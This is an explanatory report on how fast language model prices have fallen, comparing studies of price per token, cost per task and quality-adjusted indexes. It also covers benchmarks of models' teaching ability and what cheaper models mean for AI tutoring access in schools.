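# Falling language model prices and access to AI tutoring in schools

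## Tokens, benchmark scores and AI tutors

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a passage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run such models and sell access to them. An AI tutor is software that uses a language model to question, explain to and correct a pupil in conversation. Much of the interest in AI tutors comes from their cost. A human tutor must be paid for each hour of teaching, whereas the cost of running an AI tutor starts with what its maker pays for the underlying model. That price has dropped quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of accuracy has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates thirteenfold.

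It is harder to establish whether cheaper models bring tutoring to pupils who now go without it. That depends on what schools pay, which pupils use the software, and whether they learn from it.

### Tokens and bills

Companies charge for using a model by the token, a unit of text that can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters and 100 tokens at about 75 words. A 300-word explanation of long division is therefore about 400 tokens, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. The ratio varies by language, and two models can split the same sentence differently, so a word count gives only a rough estimate of the cost.

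Other companies' software uses a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a hosted model and receive a reply for a fee. Input and output text are priced separately. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest model, is listed at $0.10 and $0.50 when the input is under 100,000 tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest model on general sale, at $8 and $40. Output costs five times as much as input for all four models, and Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku at these prices.

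Price lists used to give the cost of a thousand tokens. OpenAI charged $0.002 per thousand in March 2023, when it first sold developers access to the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*. In *Pricing documentation issue on openai's site*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user says the unit changed to a million tokens because prices had fallen to awkward fractions of a cent. The user who opened the thread had mistaken a correct price of $10 per million for a misprint and proposed $0.10, which was a hundred times too low.

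GPT-6.2 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens equals $0.002 per thousand, exactly what OpenAI charged in March 2023. Sol's output costs five times more than that. Models can do more now, but a price list doesn't show this, so comparing only these two entries would suggest that prices had risen.

The cost of a tutoring conversation grows faster than its length. OpenAI treats every API request as independent, so the tutoring software must resend the earlier turns with each one, and OpenAI bills them again as input. Suppose that a pupil writes 50 tokens at each turn and the tutor answers with 150. After 20 turns they have written 4,000 tokens, but the software has sent 39,000 tokens of input, because each request includes all the previous exchanges. Doubling the conversation to 40 turns raises the total input to 158,000 tokens, about four times as many.

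Companies offset part of this with a discount on cached input tokens. When a request opens with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI reuses the intermediate results it saved and charges a reduced rate. For GPT-6.2 Sol, that rate is $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. The repeated opening must match exactly and be at least 1,024 tokens long. Saving it costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and OpenAI's standard guarantee is to keep it for 30 minutes. A tutoring company saves the most by putting its standing instructions first, so that every conversation can share them. When a pupil returns to yesterday's conversation, the pupil or the company will probably pay for most of it again without the discount.

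Many recent models also generate a long stretch of working before the answer. OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens from the user and bills them as output. A user of the company's forum works through a case in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*: 500 new input tokens, 2,000 cached ones, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 300. To find the charge, OpenAI multiplies each count by its rate and adds the results:

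charge = (input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices this comes to about 3.4 cents, including 3 cents for reasoning that the pupil never sees. Without the reasoning, the same exchange would cost less than half a cent. The price per token is the same in both cases, so the cost per task, meaning the full cost of finishing one piece of work, is more useful to a school.

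### What a benchmark score measures

Comparing prices across years also requires a measure of how well each model works. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, scored by the percentage a model gets right. One well-known benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Experts with doctorates get 65 per cent of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34 per cent even with access to the web, according to *All evaluations*, a catalogue from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Because there are so few questions, the score of a model whose true ability is 65 per cent has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models may be due to chance.

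Most benchmarks of this sort test knowledge of a subject, but teaching also requires knowing how to teach it. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this knowledge, built from Chilean examinations for teachers. One question asks which activity would best assess whether Year 2 pupils can read simple plans of their surroundings. The correct answer is to have pupils describe where places lie on a given map. Having them draw a plan of the classroom is wrong, presumably because it tests drawing a plan rather than reading one. A model could know a great deal of geography and still get this question wrong. It could also answer correctly and then tutor badly, since choosing among four answers is a different task from talking to a confused seven-year-old.

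Benchmark scores also have technical weaknesses. Some evaluators give no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and Epoch AI notes that this alone can push a model's score below the level of random guessing. It also warns that two scores on the same benchmark are hard to compare unless the same people ran both tests in the same way, because wording, settings and the service hosting the model can differ. Benchmarks can also become less useful over time. Lelièvre and colleagues point to the risk that public questions end up in models' training data, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that models now reach the top scores within months on tests meant to last for years. Once every model scores 95 per cent, a benchmark can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones, though it can still help identify the cheapest.

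### The price–performance frontier

A model is on the price–performance frontier if every cheaper model is less accurate and every more accurate model costs more. In this example, four invented models took the same test of 1,000 questions. For simplicity, the costs leave out input tokens.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens per question | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
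| Ash | $0.50 | 400 | $0.20 | 60% |
| Birch | $2 | 500 | $1.00 | 75% |
| Cedar | $1 | 2,500 | $2.50 | 72% |
| Elm | $10 | 1,200 | $12.00 | 88% |

Cedar is off the frontier because Birch costs less to run and gets more questions right, so nobody who cares only about cost and score has a reason to choose Cedar. Cedar's price per token is half of Birch's, but it generates five times as many tokens per question. Ash, Birch and Elm stay on the frontier because each is the cheapest way to reach its score. Gundlach and colleagues say that one model dominates another if it scores at least as high at no greater cost and does strictly better on at least one of the two. They likewise calculate cost by multiplying the tokens a model used on a benchmark by their prices.

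Now suppose that a year later a company releases a model that scores 75 per cent on the test for $0.10. The price of 75 per cent accuracy has fallen tenfold, although the price of Birch has not changed. Economists call a price series quality-adjusted when it corrects in this way for improvements in the product. Anyone who needs 88 per cent still pays $12 for Elm, and may soon want a model that scores 93 per cent and costs $40. The price of a given accuracy can therefore fall sharply while the price of the best available accuracy rises, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

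A frontier applies only to the benchmark used to draw it. Developers also work on speed, safety and other abilities, so a model that seems poor value on science questions may be good value for teaching reading in Swahili.

### How a pupil reaches a model

Many pupils first use a language model for free, in an app such as ChatGPT. The company that runs the app pays for the tokens and limits the cost by restricting which model free users get, how much they can use it, or both. A family that wants more can buy a subscription, which for ChatGPT cost $20 a month in March 2023, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2023). A flat fee like this has little to do with how much a pupil uses the app. At GPT-6.2 Sol's output price, $20 would buy two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words.

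Schools, districts and ministries can also buy licences for their pupils, often at a set price per pupil. These licences usually give the buyer control over accounts and data. Charges can also depend on use, and OpenAI already bills some large business customers of ChatGPT by the token.

The last route is a tutoring product that another company builds on an API. In March 2023 Quizlet, a study app that then had more than 60 million student users, launched an AI tutor called Q-Chat on the model that OpenAI had just opened to developers. Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, is another. The maker writes the model's instructions (for instance, to ask a question before giving an answer), adds lesson material, pays the model company for tokens and sets its own price for schools or parents. The maker can avoid token charges by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters the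 developer has published, on hardware it owns or rents. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle part of the frontier in November 2025.

A cut in the API price affects these routes differently. The maker of a free app may respond with a better model or looser limits, or may keep the saving. A subscription fee can stay the same for years while the model behind the product improves. A school with a fixed contract sees no change until it renews.

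### From cheaper tokens to a narrower gap

The argument that falling prices will widen access has six steps: API prices fall, the cost of tutoring one pupil for a year falls with them, companies charge schools less, pupils use the software, they learn from it, and those who had the least help before gain the most, which narrows the gap between them and other pupils. Each step needs its own evidence because it can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

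The cost per pupil depends on how many tokens an AI tutor uses as well as their price, and a tutor that switches to a reasoning model may use many more. The price schools pay also covers staff, support, sales and profit. In an invented example, if a product costs $20 a year per pupil and tokens account for $2 of that, a tenfold fall in token prices saves the school at most $1.80, or 9 per cent. Real figures would have to come from contracts and accounts. Pupils may also not use the software, even when it is free to them. If a school pays $20 each for 1,000 pupils and only 200 ever log in, it has paid $100 for each pupil it reached.

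The step from use to learning is the easiest to take for granted. Usage records can show that a pupil spent forty minutes with a tutor, but the pupil may have been copying answers. Even if pupils learn more on average, the gap between them may widen if those who gain most have their own laptop, a quiet room and a parent who pays for the better version. Gundlach and colleagues similarly worry that if the cost of running the best models keeps rising, access to them may concentrate among users with large budgets. Surveys of who uses which tools can detect unequal access, but not whether pupils learned anything from the tutor.

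To test whether an AI tutor improves learning, researchers run randomised trials. They randomly assign pupils, classes or schools either to get the tutor or to join a control group that carries on as usual. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in earlier attainment, motivation and family income, and in ways that nobody measured. Both groups sit the same test at the end, and any difference in their average scores reflects the tutor or luck. Researchers normally count everyone who was offered the tutor, because counting only those who used it would compare keen pupils with everybody else. To compare results across different tests, they divide the difference in averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. The result is called an effect size. If the tutored group averages 63 points, the control group 60, and the SD is 15, the effect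 size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift a pupil from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. With 200 pupils in each group, the margin of error around 0.2 runs from roughly zero to 0.4, so a trial of that size could barely distinguish this effect from no effect.

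## Price records: how fast a given accuracy has become cheaper

The case for cheap AI tutoring begins with API prices, which researchers can follow month by month because companies publish them and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of many price pages. The price lists alone show little change since early 2025. The table gives the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI listed in late 2026 for a top model, two middle ones and a cheap one. The last column names an older model with a similar input price, as Du (2026) recorded it in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. All prices are per million tokens, and the blended price assumes three input tokens for every output token, as is common in price studies.

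| Model | Position | Input | Output | Blended | Older model at a similar input price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Top | $8 | $40 | $16 | GPT-4 Turbo, $10 (November 2023) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Middle | $2 | $10 | $4 | GPT-4.1, $2 (April 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Middle | $2 | $10 | $4 | GPT-4.1, $2 (April 2025) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cheap | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.10 (February 2025) |

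GPT-6.2 Sol has the same input price as GPT-4.1 had 19 months earlier, but it is a much better model, so list prices alone don't reflect the improvement. Four studies have measured price changes, and their estimates range from a fall of 7 per cent a year to a thirteenfold fall. The estimates differ mostly because the studies held different things constant.

### List prices since 2020

Du, of Wuhan University, compiled 62 notable prices from 2020 to 2026, using companies' price pages and industry reports. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. In February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 600-fold drop, or nearly fourfold per year. Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat GPT-4, which had cost $30 in March 2023, on most benchmarks, so the drop at constant quality was even larger.

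Du then sorted the models into three tiers and fitted a curve of steady decline to each:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

Here P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is ln 2 ÷ λ.

| Tier (input price per million tokens) | Half-life | Fall per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy (under $0.50) | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
| Mid ($0.50 to $5) | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
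| Flagship (over $5) | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve accounts for, so at 0.03 the date is almost no help in predicting what a flagship model costs. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 at much higher prices than other models. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and o1-pro $150. Across four quarters in 2024 and 2025, reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as the rest on average, though that average depends heavily on one quarter when they cost 83 times as much. In early 2025 the premium disappeared for a while because the Chinese company DeepSeek sold its reasoning model R1 for $0.55, 96 per cent less than o1.

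The direction of these results is believable, but the rates are uncertain. They rest on only 62 prices spread over three tiers and six years, and even the best of the three curves leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The tiers are also inconsistent. Du gives GPT-4 as an example of a flagship model and then uses it as the starting point of the middle tier's decline. The middle tier's fitted starting price is about $61, although its upper limit is supposed to be $5. Sorting models by price also partly determines the result, because when a company cuts the price of a top model from $10 to $2, the model leaves the flagship tier and the prices that remain there look stable.

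### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Epoch AI avoids the problem of tiers by fixing the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different times over the past three years, using any model, reasoning setting and token limit. They measured the average cost per question, including reasoning tokens.

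The cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. Costs fell more slowly on games, by 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster on mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold. Roodman and Bye found no other major technology whose price had dropped as quickly; the cost of DNA sequencing fell about a quarter as fast by their measure. They also report coarser evidence that the trend goes back to 2021.

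The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after models first reach it, by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while few others can match its model, and that competition and better technology then remove it. Much of what an AI tutor does, such as explaining long division, may not need the newest abilities. A tutoring company using two-year-old abilities can expect further savings nearer to fivefold a year than thirteenfold, although its bill has already fallen a long way.

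Their main example is the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. At a steady rate that would be more than 80-fold a year, which fits the early, fast phase and is far above the thirteenfold average. Roodman and Bye say the starting model was o3, as does the economist Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But it was probably the smaller o3-mini, which OpenAI released on the date Roodman and Bye give, 31 January 2025. OpenAI did not release o3 until April.

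Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact, since benchmark costs only approximate what customers pay. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the report does not measure average prices. The thirteenfold figure describes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears. A company that makes an AI tutor can rarely do that, because each switch means rewriting instructions and checking again that the tutor behaves well with children.

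### Estimating the trend by regression

Gundlach and colleagues used a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with others. They took prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages from April 2024 to November 2025, always using the cheapest provider. Token counts from Epoch AI's tests then gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. Their equation is:

log(cost of benchmark run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

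The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where gains are hard to make, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 68. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, and ε is the variation the equation does not explain. For GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of a given score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

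The main results cover only models that were on the price–performance frontier at the time. The 90 per cent intervals show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Benchmark | Fall per year, frontier models | 90% interval | Fall per year, all models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
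| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 |

The "five- to tenfold" figure in the paper's summary is rounded from the frontier column. The intervals are wide. The software repair estimate is based on 13 price records, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that the cost had risen. The science and mathematics results are more certain. The cost falls more slowly when the researchers include models that a thrifty buyer would ignore. They think this is because developers also work on speed and on abilities that a given benchmark does not test.

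When the researchers grouped models by GPQA score, the cost of the highest-scoring group fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest-scoring group fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Epoch AI's finding that new abilities get cheaper fastest. It also means that an AI tutor running on a weak, already cheap model would benefit least from further price falls.

On the three benchmarks, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even while the price per token fell, because each extra point of accuracy at the top takes much more computation. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next gain needs a hundred times as much computation, the bill rises tenfold.

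Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress on GPQA Diamond came from this extra spending. Frontier models' scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 once the researchers held cost constant. At the first rate, a score of 50 per cent would rise to about 79 per cent in a year, and at the second to about 66 per cent. The extra spending mattered much less in mathematics and software. In mathematics, a model that cost $0.10 to test did about as well as a model that cost $1 had done three months before.

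Epoch AI argues that the best answers may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching any given level of accuracy falls so fast. That helps a school that can wait, though the price records don't measure whether using last year's model affects how well students learn fractions.

### A price index for language models

Official statisticians have long tracked prices by following the same product from one month to the next and averaging the changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied this matched-model method to language models and compared it with one that adjusts for quality. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, and the main comparison runs from January 2025 to July 2026.

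The matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own price a month earlier, fell by only 0.07 log points (about 7 per cent) a year, because companies seldom change the price of a model already on sale. It misses most of the improvement, because a new model enters the comparison only in its second month on sale. If a company launches a far better model at the old one's price, the index shows no change.

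Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, the kind that economists have long used for computers. It estimates what buyers pay for quality, then asks how the price of the same quality changes. Zhu first combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model, using a method from educational testing that allows for some benchmarks being harder than others. A regression then relates prices to capability:

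log(price) = α + β × capability + (effect of the month) + ε

The month effects track the price of a model of fixed capability. That price fell by 0.51 log points, or 40 per cent, a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 per cent a year, so the whole decline comes from the rise in capability, which was 1.46 standard deviations over the period.

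Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models first appeared in the data. Removing GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, reduces the September drop by 43 per cent. The central estimate for January to July 2026 is a rise of about 5 per cent, although the interval includes a fall of 17 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave a faster decline, 0.73 log points or 52 per cent a year, because Zhu had taken the August 2026 prices from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archives, and the change of source looked like a price cut. The typical change among the 203 models with a price in both July and August was zero.

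Zhu's index has limits as a guide to a tutor's future costs. It uses list prices, so it leaves out discounts for large customers, for requests processed in bulk and for cached input. It also gives an obscure model the same weight as a popular one. Zhu could check the effect of popularity only for 56 models in 2025, using usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Their quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year when all models counted equally, and more than 20-fold when they were weighted by usage. The uncertainty intervals are wide, but the results suggest that customers move to models that have become better value, and that an unweighted index understates their savings.

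### When models have seen the questions

All of these quality adjustments rely on benchmark scores, which may overstate how good newer models are if their training data included public test questions. A price series that doesn't correct for inflated scores will show a larger fall in price for a given quality than buyers received.

Zhu looked for signs of this problem, known as contamination, in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. A benchmark fails the test if it is easier for models from some years than for equally capable models from other years. Zhu could test nine of the ten, and six failed. The failures are consistent with contamination but do not prove it, since models from different years also differ in how developers trained them.

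Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated price fall from 40 to 29 per cent a year. The new interval includes the possibility that prices rose. Two other ways of handling errors in the capability scores gave falls of 53 and 59 per cent with all the benchmarks, and 30 and 32 per cent without the suspect ones.

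A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability as well as their order, so suspect benchmarks can change the index even when they leave the ranking the same. In Zhu's data, including those benchmarks roughly doubled the estimated value to buyers of each step in capability. The central estimates still show quality-adjusted prices falling at least four times as fast as the matched-model index, but the size of the fall is less certain than any single interval suggests.

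Contamination could affect the other measurements too. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues both use GPQA Diamond, and the regression has no term for contamination. If some of the questions were in GPT-5.6 Luna's training data, its 75 per cent score would overstate the scientific ability available at $0.0004 a question. Neither estimate would collapse, because no plausible amount of leaked material explains a 725-fold difference in cost, but leaks could more easily explain a fivefold fall for an older or weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests, and its current index uses newer tests of office work, coding and science. These measurements don't show whether a cheap model answers teaching questions well, which needs a separate test.

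### Why the estimates differ

Some studies report fold changes and others report percentages or log points, which makes their results look further apart or closer together than they are. The table puts the results on one scale, and its last column shows what a bill of $10 would become after two years at each rate.

| Measurement | What stays constant | Fall per year | $10 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
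| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | 7% (1.07-fold) | $8.69 |
| Du, flagship tier | Position in the price range | 18% (1.2-fold) | $6.80 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Estimated capability, averaged over models on sale | 40% (1.7-fold) | $3.61 |
| Du, economy tier | Position in the price range | 47% (1.9-fold) | $2.84 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Score, for frontier models | 81% (5.3-fold) | $0.35 |
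| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | Score, for frontier models | 91% (11.7-fold) | $0.07 |
| Roodman and Bye, five benchmarks | Score, by the cheapest route | 92% (13-fold) | $0.06 |

Which of these price trends applies to a tutoring company depends on how it chooses models. If it never changes its model, its price per token will fall by about 7 per cent a year, as in Zhu's matched-model series. If it moves to the newest model in the same price range, it pays roughly what it did before and gets a better model. It makes the large savings if it keeps quality fixed and constantly searches for the cheapest way to get that quality.

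Gundlach and colleagues found slower price declines than Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They count the tokens each model used, and recent models use more. Their data begin in April 2024, which leaves out an earlier phase when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the fastest declines had occurred in the previous year and might not continue.

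Dates alone don't explain the difference, though. Epoch AI's GPQA example covers almost the same period as Zhu's index, yet it shows a 725-fold fall while the index fell by about half. Part of the gap comes from averaging, because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest one that is good enough. The lowest price among strong models, which Zhu defined as those above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025, fell by 57 per cent a year, faster than the index but far short of 13-fold.

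Much of the remaining fall probably comes from using fewer tokens per question. The most expensive Claude model in the price table costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, so a 725-fold fall is hard to explain by token prices alone. GPT-5.6 Luna almost certainly used far fewer tokens per question than the model it replaced. At the output price of Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.0004 buys 800 tokens, or around 600 words. Prices per token do not reflect savings from using fewer tokens.

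### Price per token and cost per task

Recent evidence mostly points to a steep fall in the cost of whole tasks, although a lower price per token can go with a higher cost per task, as it did for the invented model Cedar. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis's cost measurements to estimate that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's tests fell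 about 73-fold a year. The last two estimates use the same firm's index but differ by more than a factor of two, which is a reason to treat such figures as rough.

Limited token data kept Zhu from confirming any fall in the quality-adjusted cost per completed task. Zhu calculated cost per task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu applied the same count to every earlier month. Two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. Three versions of the series gave yearly changes of +36, +120 and −38 per cent (+0.31, +0.79 and −0.48 log points), and all three intervals include zero.

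Zhu also notes that the data include only 14 of the 87 models that made up Epoch AI's price–performance frontier over the same months, so they cannot be used to test the thirteenfold figure. Nor are they evidence that the cost of completed work has stayed level. A better test would need monthly token counts.

Even a reliable figure for cost per task leaves out part of the cost of real work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that finishing an open-ended job also involves repeated attempts, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected this total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The reader gave no data, but the argument applies to schools, where paying a teacher to read through the AI tutor's conversations at the end of the day costs the same even if token prices fall.

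### Why prices fell

Prices have fallen because developers found ways to do the same work with less computation, chips improved, and companies competed for customers. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes using open-weight models. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. If that is right, falling prices for open-weight models reflect better technology, and any additional fall in prices across all models reflects shrinking profit margins.

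On GPQA Diamond, frontier models as a whole became 5.3 times cheaper a year, and open-weight ones 4.6 times cheaper. The researchers attributed the ratio between the two, about 1.15, to competition. They then assumed that hardware of a given performance gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for what they call algorithmic progress, which covers every improvement other than hardware. In mathematics, the same steps give 3.3 for algorithmic progress, 1.43 for hardware and 2.5 for competition.

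Algorithmic progress of about threefold a year thus accounts for the largest part of the fall on both benchmarks, but the split is much less precise than it looks. The open-weight estimate for GPQA Diamond has an interval from 2.2 to 9.6. The hardware figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate whose title gives an improvement in performance per dollar of about 30 per cent a year. That lowers cost by only 23 per cent, which raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only the frontier, the fall on GPQA Diamond was 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no fall at all.

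Several technical improvements have made models cheaper to run. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides much of the network into specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion for each token. Du calculates that this cuts the computation per token 18-fold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Engineers can also store parameters with fewer digits, or have a small model draft text for a larger one to check, which is faster than having the larger one write every token. A tutoring company gets these savings without doing anything if its supplier passes them on.

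Hardware's role is disputed. Du attributes almost none of the fall to it: hardware contributed −0.9 per cent of the cost reduction, and a residual, which Du credits to software and model design, accounted for 103.7 per cent. However, the residual contains everything the calculation did not measure, including lower profit margins, so it cannot show that better software caused the whole fall. Chips may also have improved more for running language models than the usual measures suggest. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which a count of calculations per second misses. These figures measure total capacity, not price, but they suggest that a hardware factor of 1.43 could be too low.

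Du dates the start of intense competition to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the similarly performing GPT-4, and DeepSeek offered V2 for $0.14. Du tested every possible date for a trend change and chose the one with the strongest statistical signal, giving a p-value of 0.005. That p-value is too small, because searching many dates will usually turn up a strong-looking result by chance. Still, the market did become less concentrated. By Du's figures, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in 18 months. DeepSeek's $0.55 reasoning model also suggests that much of o1's $15 price was margin.

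Future prices depend partly on why prices have fallen so far. Better algorithms and chips can keep lowering costs as long as engineers find improvements, but a company can cut its margin only once. Prices may even be below cost. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. List prices cannot settle this because they show what a company charges, not what it spends. A school deciding whether to rely on an AI tutor for several years would need to know both.

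## Benchmark tests of teaching: what cheap models get right

The steep price falls apply to answering test questions correctly, mostly in mathematics and science. A tutor also has to find the step where a pupil went wrong, judge how much help to give and stay accurate for a whole lesson. Researchers have tested models on each of these abilities, and cheap models nearly match expensive ones on some but do much worse on others.

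### Knowledge about teaching

The Pedagogy Benchmark, which Lelièvre and colleagues built from Chilean teachers' examinations, is the closest thing to a record of what AI teaching ability costs. They extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions from exams set between 2017 and 2023, translated them into English and removed duplicates. A specialist in teaching then discarded questions that tested only subject knowledge or depended on Chilean law or culture. That left 920 questions, plus a separate set of 223 on special educational needs. The researchers gave models 21 of the 920 as worked examples and tested them on the other 899.

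The 97 models tested scored between 28 per cent, for Meta's very small Llama 3.2 1B, and 89 per cent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn about 25 per cent. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate that a trainee teacher would score about 50 per cent, but this comparison probably favours the models. Nobody had recorded teachers' answers to individual questions, so the researchers used the average mark on the exam paper each question came from, and those papers also tested subject knowledge. They also dropped about a tenth of the questions after most models got them wrong and a check found flaws such as ambiguous wording, but the teachers had faced those questions too.

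The best score available at $0.10 per million input tokens rose from 50 per cent in April 2024 to 70 per cent in November 2024 and 82 per cent in June 2025. In April 2024 the best score at any price was 76 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which cost $15 per million input tokens. In June 2025 Qwen 3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 74 per cent at 3.5 cents, less than 1/400 of the price of Claude 3 Opus.

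These figures count only input prices because the test requires a single-letter reply. They leave out the reasoning tokens that many of the best models generate. At Claude Haiku 5.5's current prices, a 500-token question costs $0.00005 and 1,000 reasoning tokens cost $0.0005, so counting only input would leave out about 91% of the total cost.

All 97 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's cheap models probably score higher. Their scores would be harder to interpret, because newer models are more likely to have trained on the questions and answers, which are now public. The benchmark does not test tutoring itself, and Lelièvre and colleagues did not check how closely its scores track those on general knowledge tests, so it may partly measure skill at multiple-choice questions.

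### Finding the mistake

In early 2025, models were much better at solving a problem than at finding a mistake in someone else's solution. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) gave models step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and asked for the first wrong step. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 90 per cent of the problems but scored 0.37 out of 1 for locating the mistake. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B solved 60 per cent and scored 0.41.

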